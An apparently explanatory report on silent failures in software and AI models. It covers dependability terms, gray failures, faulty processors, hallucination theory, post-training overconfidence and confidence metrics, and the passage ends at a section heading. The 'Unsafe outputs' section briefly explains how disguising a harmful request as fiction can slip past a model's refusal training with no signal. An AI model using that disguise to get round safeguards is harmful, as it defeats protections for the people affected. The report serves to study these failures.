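# Silent failure in probabilistic AI components and how to evaluate it

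## Crashes, error codes and failures that give no signal

A silent failure is a wrong or unsafe output that a system delivers with no error, warning or other sign of a problem. Conventional software often fails visibly. For example, a Python program that divides by zero stops with a message naming the cause, as PyTamaro's *ZeroDivisionError* page illustrates. An image classifier, which learns from labelled pictures to assign each new picture one label from a fixed list, gives no such signal when none of its labels fit. If a classifier of cats, dogs and horses is given a photograph of a suitcase, it returns "cat", "dog" or "horse" in the same format and at the same speed as for a photograph of a cat.

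A typical classifier's calculation has no step that fails when the label is wrong, in the way that a division by zero fails. The classifier computes a score z for every label, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and returns the label with the largest number. The usual conversion, the softmax, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier returns a label for any picture, and training often leaves the largest number high even when that label is wrong.

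### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable computers, for telephone exchanges or aircraft, developed a vocabulary for failure long before machine learning was common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out definitions that go back to a joint committee of 1980. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of the error.

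Suppose a programmer types a wrong exchange rate into a payroll program. This fault stays dormant until the company pays somebody abroad. The program then holds a wrong sum in memory, which is an error. If another step overwrites the sum before payday, no harm follows. If the program sends the wrong sum out as a payment order, it has failed. For the bank that receives the order, this failure is an external fault, which can start the same sequence again.

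Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the function a system should fulfil rather than its written specification. A program can therefore meet its specification and still fail if the specification is incomplete or wrong. People may then recognise the failure only from its consequences.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish *signalled* failures, where a mechanism inside the system detects the loss of correct service and warns the user, from *unsignalled* failures, where the user gets no warning. The detecting mechanism can itself go wrong, by raising a *false alarm* when nothing has failed or by giving no warning when something has. Silent failure in a classifier or a language model is unsignalled failure in this sense, and is nearly always what they call a content failure, meaning that the information arrives on time but is wrong.

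Several terms describe how a system behaves once something has gone wrong. A *fail-stop* system fails only by halting, at least to an acceptable extent. *Fail-fast* code checks its inputs and state at many points, and reports and stops at the first sign of trouble instead of carrying on with doubtful data. A *fail-safe* system has only minor failures, whose harm is comparable to the benefit of normal service. For example, a railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks delays trains but does not make them collide. An aircraft's flight controls must not stop when something fails, so they have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a fault, usually because a spare unit takes over.

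"Silent failure" has two nearly opposite meanings. In the dependability literature, a *fail-silent* system gives no output at all when it fails, and "silent failure" means this absence of service. Engineers consider it desirable because other machines can treat a missing message as a sign of trouble and have received nothing false. In machine learning, the phrase has come to mean an output that arrives as usual but is wrong. The developers of FAME, a monitor that checks AI components while they run, use it in this second sense, as does the rest of this report.

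### Silent failure in conventional software

Even with division by zero, whether the mistake stops the program depends on what the designers of the number format decided. In Java, dividing a whole number by zero raises an exception, which halts the program unless other code handles it. The passage of the Java specification quoted in the coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University also states that the built-in integer operators give no indication of overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. Adding 10 to 2,147,483,640 in the usual 32-bit format gives −2,147,483,646. An account balance would turn negative, and the program would keep running. According to an older copy of the specification on Microsoft's site, dividing the most negative integer by −1 returns the same negative integer. For numbers with a decimal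 point, Java follows a different arithmetic standard, under which division by zero yields "infinity" or "not a number" and raises no exception.

In *Gray Failure*, which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) report that, in their experience, subtle faults they call gray failures lay behind most cloud incidents. A gray failure occurs when at least one application that uses a system detects a problem while the system's own monitoring reports that it is healthy. In one type of incident, a driver bug cut virtual machines (the software computers that customers rent) off from the network. The monitoring relied on heartbeats, regular messages confirming that a machine is running. These travelled by a separate local route that still worked, so recovery did not begin until a customer complained.

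Redundancy protects against failures that the system can detect, but gray failure can also make it harmful, and Huang and colleagues found cases in which adding redundancy lowered availability. Suppose a network has n central switches and each user request fans out to m servers. The chance that a request passes through one particular switch is 1 − ((n−1)/n)ᵐ, which is 99.7% for four switches and twenty servers. If that switch crashes, the network routes traffic around it and few users are affected. If it drops packets at random, the routing protocol typically leaves it in service, and nearly every request passes through it. Each added switch is another that may fail in this way.

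Gray failures usually leave generic traces, such as timeouts. In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) studied a harder class, in which a program spread over many machines violates one of its guarantees while appearing to run normally. They sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems. On average, 39% of the failures were silent, ranging from 20% for the database MongoDB to 57% for the search engine Elasticsearch. The true share could be higher, since nobody files a bug report for a failure they haven't noticed.

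A typical silent failure occurred in ZooKeeper, a service that programs use to track which machines are available. Its documentation guarantees that certain records disappear once the client that created them disconnects. In one production incident, a client crashed but its record remained, so other programs kept trying to connect to a machine that was gone. In another failure, Kafka, a message-passing system, confirmed to clients that their messages were safe when some had already been lost.

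Of the 109 silent failures that Lou and colleagues examined closely, 87% violated guarantees stated explicitly in the specification, the documentation or the user's own settings, and in 73% the developers already had a test covering the guarantee. The tests tended to exercise a different scenario from the one that triggered the failure, and the documentation was written in prose that no machine could check. MongoDB, which had the lowest share of silent failures among the nine systems, also differed in that its developers leave assertions switched on in production. An assertion is a line of code that halts the program if a stated condition does not hold at that point. Some MongoDB users had crashes after upgrades as a result, and the developers chose to fix the underlying bugs and keep the assertions. One system out of nine is weak evidence that assertions made the difference, and ordinary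 assertions detect only a limited range of failures. Lou and colleagues judged that better sanity checks of the usual kind could have caught only about 9% of the failures, because most such checks test whether a function's inputs are plausible, not whether the system has done what it guaranteed.

### Processors that compute wrongly

A processor can also return a wrong result, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook (now Meta) traced missing database files to one core, an independent calculating unit, in one machine. Before decompressing a file, the software computed its size and skipped it if the size was zero. After long debugging, the engineers reduced the fault to a single calculation. On core 59, the whole-number part of 1.1 to the 53rd power always came out as 0 instead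 of 156, although the same core correctly gave 142 for the 52nd power. No sign of the fault appeared in the machine's event logs, kernel logs or health monitoring.

This core was one of many. Tests across hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of faulty processors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few such cores per several thousand machines at Google and called them "mercurial". *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of more than a million processors tested at Alibaba's cloud, 3.61 in 10,000 had defects that could silently corrupt data. The three companies count different things (processors, cores, machines), but their figures are all on the order of one in a thousand, so a large data centre almost certainly has some faulty processor at work at any moment.

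Crashes are far more common than silent corruption but do less harm than one might expect, because server software is built to handle them by having another machine take over and restart the work. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a method for finding faulty processors with automatically generated tests, points out that most server software has no comparable tolerance for corruption that nobody observes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose cloud provider returns an account balance that is too low. No backup takes over, because every available signal indicates that the query succeeded.

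Hardware faults of this kind also affect AI systems. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits during the training of two small language models, corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps. Most faults in the forward calculation, in which the model processes its input, caused a visible jump in the training error that later steps gradually repaired. Faults in the query and key calculations, which determine how strongly each word in a text bears on the others, barely moved the training error at the time but left the largest deviation at the end, so the training error curve was a misleading guide to which faults mattered most. Xia and colleagues also cite an estimate from the team behind Google's Gemini models that silent corruption could affect training at its scale every one to two weeks.

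### Checks for code and checks for answers

Conventional software also fails silently, often enough that AI components differ from it only in degree. The larger difference is that more checks are available for conventional software. A type checker rejects a program that tries to add a date to a surname, and an assertion halts a program whose account totals no longer balance. Many tasks also have an exact specification. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that a sorted list contains all the original items in the right order.

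Researchers have extended such checks to the silent failures described above. Oathkeeper, a tool that Lou, Jing and Huang built, infers general rules from the tests developers wrote after past failures and enforces those rules while the system runs. It detected six of seven later failures and slowed the systems by 1.27% on average. In a 2025 follow-up, *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues turned existing tests into runtime checks, which caught 15 of 20 real silent failures. Orthrus detects errors caused by faulty processors by repeating selected calculations on a different core and comparing the results. In trials with artificial errors, it found 87% of the corruptions with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four.

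All of these tools compare the system's behaviour with something exact, either a rule in a developer's test or a calculation with a single right result. When a language model gives the wrong year for a treaty, a type check confirms only that the answer is a four-digit number. Repeating the calculation on another core with the same settings produces the same wrong year, because the processor performed every multiplication correctly. An assertion could catch the error only if the programmer already knew the right year, in which case there would be no need to ask the model. The component has done what its code specifies but has failed at its function, which was to give a true answer. Avižienis and colleagues allowed for this gap between specification and function, but here nobody can close it by writing a better specification.

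This does not hold for everything a model produces. If it writes a program, other code can test it, and if it writes a formal proof, a proof checker can verify each step. Such checks are possible when the output has a specification a machine can check, but much of what people ask of language models has no such specification.

### Models, agents and measures of warning

A *probabilistic component* is a part of a system that bases its output on statistical patterns in data, so its output is likely to be right but never certain to be. A *language model* is a probabilistic component that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it picks one. The pick is often a weighted random draw, which is why the same question can get different answers. The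 process follows the same steps whether the resulting sentence is true or false.

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. The model only produces text. Ordinary code called the *harness* reads each tool request in that text, sends it to the tool and returns the result to the model, until the model produces a final message or the harness reaches a limit. The harness receives an error code if the booking system is down, but not if the agent cancels the wrong customer's flight, because that call succeeds and the harness works as designed.

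To find out that the wrong flight was cancelled, someone has to compare the booking records with what the customer wanted. The right answer or end state, established independently, is called the *ground truth*. Evaluators can prepare it in advance for a test, but in daily use it is usually missing or becomes known later through a complaint.

Without ground truth, operators look for substitutes. One is *confidence*, a number meant to express how likely an output is to be right, which a model produces or somebody derives from it. The softmax value of 0.936 for "cat" is one candidate. A component has good *calibration* if these numbers match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Good calibration alone isn't enough to find the errors. A component that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right four times in five is perfectly calibrated, but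 its confidence numbers don't help operators pick out the wrong answers.

A warning mechanism needs other measures. For example, a monitor might review 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and flag 60, of which 40 are wrong. Its *recall*, the share of wrong outputs that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The other ten wrong outputs remain silent failures. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. The other 20 flags are false alarms, affecting about 2% of the 950 good outputs.

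Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. A better component might get only 5 outputs in 1,000 wrong. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the same monitor would catch four of those and also flag about 21 good outputs. Precision would drop to 16%, and whoever reads the flags would see roughly five false alarms for each real failure.

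## Why a trained model answers when it does not know

### A choice with no "none of these"

If a classifier gives its three labels scores of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials in the softmax formula are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the first label gets 7.39 / 9.39, or 79%. Doubling the scores to 4, 0 and 0 raises this to 96%. The change doesn't affect the ranking of the labels or add any information about the picture, but anyone who reads the percentage as confidence would now expect about one error in 28 such answers instead of one in five.

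Because the softmax values must add up to one, the labels share all the probability and leave none for "none of these". The formula also depends only on the differences between the scores, not on their general level. Scores of −8, −10 and −10 might mean that the picture resembles none of the labels, but they give the first label the same 79% as scores of 2, 0 and 0. A developer can add a fourth label, "other", but the classifier has to learn that label from examples too, and it may still label a picture unlike those examples as a cat.

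Training also favours large scores. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label, averaged over the training examples. The loss on an example is 0.24 if the right label gets 79% and 0.04 if it gets 96%. A network that already labels all its training examples correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. When it mislabels a new picture, the scaling also inflates the probability it gives to the wrong label.

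A language model makes this kind of choice once per token, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Unlike the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, it can produce the answer "I don't know". But it selects that text by probability, like any other continuation. No separate step checks whether the model has the relevant knowledge and inserts "I don't know" if it doesn't.

### Near-certainty far from the training data

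In one large family of networks, confidence can rise as the input moves further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the scores are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a table of weights and a is a list of constants.

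If an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the scores and the gaps between them change in proportion to α, as in the doubling example above. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become 4, 0 and 0, and later 10, 0 and 0, which gives the first label a confidence of 99.99%. For almost any x, a large enough α brings the confidence in one label arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof assumes only that no two labels have identical weights in the region, and Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition.

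Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the gaps between scores eventually outgrow any constant. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't catch these answers either, since their confidence is high. Some classifiers don't have this problem. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the input's distance to the training examples, give every label nearly the same probability when the input is far from every training example.

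The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up without limit. It also doesn't cover language models, which contain operations that are not linear within regions. To reduce overconfidence in image classifiers, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and rewarded the classifier for giving every label equal probability on them. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. The method requires developers to decide in advance what unfamiliar inputs look like.

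### How error-free text still produces errors

What language models learn from text is another source of confident mistakes. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

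The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use *hallucination* to mean a plausible falsehood. Their main theorem concerns *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. The resulting model is called a *base model*. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so its explanation of hallucinations does not depend on such statements.

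The proof compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and let err be the probability that the model generates a text from E. Then set up a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test: count a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of texts that this "is-it-valid" test gets wrong, then

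err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake in the test:

- **Accepted falsehoods.** Each false text has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the test errors.
- **Rejected truths.** Suppose that true texts below the threshold make up 30% of the training distribution. A model that matches this distribution also puts about 30% of its probability below the threshold. The true texts there can absorb only a little of it, at most |V|/|E|, because each holds no more than 1/|E|. The rest falls on falsehoods.

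The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from that match. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to texts above the threshold. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, and if δ were large, multiplying all the model's probabilities above the threshold by a single factor would lower that loss. A training run that has converged therefore leaves δ small. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. It compares the model with its training distribution at one threshold, whereas calibration usually compares confidence with how often the answers are right.

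### Birthdays and facts seen once

For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a model has never seen any of the birthdays in question and gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance, each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects everything, including the true dates, and gets half the test wrong. Since δ is zero, the formula gives err ≥ 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

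Real training text repeats some people's birthdays thousands of times and contains others once or never. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item drawn is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus are each the only mention of someone's birthday, about a fifth of future questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthday isn't in the corpus. A base model treats these questions like similar ones, declining to answer about as often as people do in the training text and otherwise giving a date.

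For N training examples and a share sr of facts seen once, the *singleton rate*, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this as a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, expect a base model to get at least 20% of them wrong. The rule needs a lot of data. With δ at zero and 100 million training examples, the formula gives a floor of 18%. With one million, the sample-size term alone subtracts almost 12 points, and the guaranteed floor drops to under 8%. The theorem also includes an upper bound, by which some calibrated model exists with an error rate of about 20.1% in the larger case, so for large corpora the estimate is close to exact.

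The result assumes that the training text contains no errors and that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training. Relaxing either assumption would probably raise the error rate. A more restrictive assumption is that each fact has a single right answer that is random and independent of every other fact. This fits birthdays well but not native languages, which a model can often infer from a person's country of birth.

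The singleton rate does not account for every hallucination. It is zero for most country capitals, so it sets no floor on errors there, which fits how rarely models get capitals wrong. But publications are usually mentioned several times online, and models have still been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents such facts poorly. They give the same explanation for why DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. Models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and counted one.

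*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier form of the bound, which left out questions and "I don't know" replies. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested that form on bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the bound allows a hallucination rate well below the singleton rate.

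Miao and Kearns then deliberately disturbed the calibration of a small language model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times each late in training. Calibration got worse and hallucinations fell by about 40%, as the formula permits. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. The models were small and the data artificial, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the study for the journal that published it. The study is better evidence for the link between rare facts and hallucination than for any particular number.

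### Objections to the argument

Although the theorem implies that calibrated models must hallucinate, Kalai and colleagues argue in the preprint that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Several writers had already argued that it is inevitable in general. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would violate their weak calibration condition, because it would decline far more often than people do in the training text, but developers do not have to preserve that condition after pretraining. The argument is logically sound, though the example is a very narrow system. The preprint also cites work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid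 outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) disputes a different part of the account. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after pretraining largely because most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov instead blame the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce a continuation and has no internal state that represents not knowing, so changing the rewards can alter the style of its answers but not the need to generate one. As evidence they cite their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. In their experiments it prevented all false answers.

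The pretraining theorem holds for any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, so replacing the transformer would not remove the error floor. The oracle experiment does not settle the dispute either, because a checker with access to the right answers would stop errors whatever their cause. Models can also decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the questions and a wrong answer to 21%. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, declined 3% and got 77% wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger point when they describe declining as one more learned pattern of text. How well that pattern matches real gaps in a model's knowledge is an empirical question, and there is evidence that models carry some usable information about their own errors.

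The blogger russabbott objects in *Why language models hallucinate* that OpenAI's explanation confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. This is fair as a description of the pretraining objective, which rewards likely text and has no term for truth. But the theorem does not assume that truth is the model's objective. It takes any division of texts into valid and erroneous and measures how much probability the model gives to the erroneous ones.

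### What later training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, which often has three stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, commonly done by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In *reinforcement learning*, it generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. None of these stages necessarily preserves the match with ordinary text that keeps a base model calibrated. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reprints diagrams showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on this work, Vempala (2025) attributed the worse calibration to penalising "I don't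 know" as heavily as an error.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, traced the change stage by stage in Tülu 3, a series of models with published training data and intermediate versions. They asked each version the same 22,267 factual questions and measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the tokens in its answer. The final training stage used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify.

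| Version of Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) | Right, with confidence of 95% or more | Wrong, with confidence of 95% or more | Share of these confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

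Confident errors grew more than thirteenfold. Much of that growth reflects a general rise in confidence, since confident right answers also nearly quadrupled. In a well-calibrated model, no more than about 5% of answers given with over 95% confidence should be wrong. Only the base model met that standard. An operator who accepted all answers above 95% would get far more answers from the final version than from the base model, but the share of wrong answers would be roughly three times as high.

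Across five other pairs of base and finished models with up to 14 billion parameters, Huang, Li and colleagues report 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training. Errors increased in every pair, but the multiples are unreliable. Different parts of the paper give 38, 23 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama base model, and with counts this small, the ratio depends heavily on which one is used.

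They also attribute most of the effect to the model's changed weights and only a minor part to the chat format in which finished models receive questions. When they removed the chat format, however, about half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama-3-8B. Both causes matter, and the format accounts for the larger part in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

Huang, Li and colleagues attribute the effect of DPO to the widening gaps between scores. For each pair of answers, the DPO loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger Δ always lowers the loss, so the pressure to widen the gap weakens as Δ grows but never reaches zero, even when the model lacks the knowledge to tell the two answers apart.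 The researchers also tested a version of the loss that caps the gap. Over eight passes through the data with Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO raised confident errors from 1,630 to 2,409, while the capped version ended at 1,559. After a single pass the two differed by only 2.4%, so the cap mainly prevents the damage of prolonged training and leaves most of the existing overconfidence in place.

Studies differ on which training stage does the harm. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data using the small model Qwen3-4B and found good calibration after supervised fine-tuning but worse calibration after DPO and reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, however, fine-tuning had already quadrupled the confident errors. This may be because the Qwen model was trained on labelled answers to the kinds of task on which it was tested, while Tülu 3 was fine-tuned on a broad mixture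 of 940,000 examples and tested on trivia. Cross-entropy loss rewards calibration on the training data, but that does not guarantee calibration on other questions.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how varied a model's answers are and found almost no change along the Tülu 3 series. It drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by the words they shared. All ten fell into one group for 0% of the questions with the base model and 0.5% with the final version. The figure was 4% for Zephyr, which had undergone a different kind of DPO, and 28.5% for Qwen3-14B. The damage therefore depends on the training recipe. The two results for Tülu 3 can both be true because the answers were grouped by wording. The base model's ten answers fell into more than nine groups on average, but answers phrased in ten different ways may still contain the same wrong name.

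### Unsafe outputs

A model can fail to behave safely in the same silent way. Developers train an assistant to refuse dangerous requests by giving it examples of such requests with suitable replies, which makes refusal likely when a new request resembles the examples. As a simplification, suppose the model chooses between refusing and complying based on a score for each. A plainly worded request for a poison recipe might score 3 for refusing and 0 for complying, which gives a 95% chance of refusal. If somebody disguises the request as a scene from a novel, the features that raised the refusal score may be missing, and the scores might be 0 and 3. The model then has a 95% chance of complying. The software reports no error when it complies, because training gave the model a tendency to refuse, not a rule that the software could check. An operator who counts refusals can't distinguish this failure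 from a harmless question, since neither adds to the count.

Kalai and colleagues list this problem, known as *distribution shift*, among the causes of ordinary factual errors, because a model may give a wrong answer to a question that differs greatly from its training text. Their theorem allows E to be any set of undesirable texts, including unsafe ones, but the resulting bound is of little use for unsafe texts. Most requests have a great many safe replies, and once these outnumber the unsafe ones, |V|/|E|, which is tiny for birthdays, exceeds one and the lower bound falls below zero. The theorem also describes base models, whereas developers add most safety behaviour later. The case for treating unsafe outputs as silent failures therefore depends on the mechanism rather than the bound.

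The same mechanism can keep a safeguard outside the model from being triggered. Hein and colleagues write that an unfamiliar input should bring in other sensors in autonomous driving, or a doctor in medical diagnosis. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a radiologist whenever the classifier's confidence is below 90%. If the scan comes from a new type of machine and is unlike anything in the training data, the classifier may still label it "healthy" with 99% confidence. The hospital's software, working as designed, then doesn't send the scan to the radiologist.

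## Confidence signals and how well they separate right answers from wrong

A rule like the hospital's can work only if confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Language models have several possible confidence signals, which differ in the computation and model access they require and in the errors they miss.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Researchers test a confidence signal on questions with known answers. Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

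ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

AUROC uses only the order of the confidence numbers. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence:

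AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ · tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers).

Suppose three models each answer ten questions, get six right and have an average confidence of 60%.

| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten answers at 60%, six right | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | Five at 80%, three right; five at 40%, three right | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
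| C | Five at 80%, four right; five at 40%, two right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Model B is well calibrated on average, because its average confidence equals its accuracy. But across its 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in six, lower confidence in six and equal confidence in twelve. If an operator discards the answers with 40% confidence, three right answers and two wrong ones are lost, and the error rate stays at 40%. Model A is no more useful, despite its perfect ECE. Discarding the less confident half helps only with model C, where it cuts the error rate to 20%.

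ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin covering all confidence levels, model B would score a perfect 0. Dividing a model's scores by a constant can greatly improve ECE but barely improves AUROC, because it hardly changes the ranking of the answers.

### Signals from a single answer

Token probabilities need the least extra computation of any confidence signal, since the model computes them anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, or averaging their logarithms to avoid penalising long answers, gives one number per answer. The operator needs access to the probabilities, which some providers withhold. A token probability reflects the model's confidence in a wording as well as in a fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's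 capital Paris", which divide the probability of one right answer among them.

A newer method uses the *entropy* of the model's probabilities at each token, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and the highest entropy within an answer. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that generate many answers per question.

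An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This uses a few extra tokens and works through any interface, but the stated confidence is generated text and may have little to do with accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open models, all small enough for one graphics processor, to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between estimate and accuracy was 0.04, which means there was almost no linear relationship.

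Larger models also overstate their confidence on very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, built with the Center for AI Safety, contains 2,500 expert-level questions and asks for a confidence estimate with each answer. Its calibration error squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. When the exam first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures of 1 May 2026:

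| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44% | 38% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36% | 47% |

These figures probably exaggerate overconfidence in ordinary use. The organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case a confident right answer counts as a confident error. According to an earlier copy of the article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could have wrong answer keys.

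*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), which reports a quick experiment published in December, found that models released later in 2026 underestimated their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of general capability. The experiment measured models' estimates of their general ability, not their confidence in particular answers, so it does not show whether newer models are still overconfident on hard questions.

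Kadavath and colleagues introduced a third signal, *P(True)*, in 2022. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True". This takes one more short pass through the model and, again, access to probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that also showed the model alternative answers and a few solved examples. Its AUROC averaged 0.698 over 30 combinations of model and task and seemed to improve with model size.

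### Agreement between repeated answers

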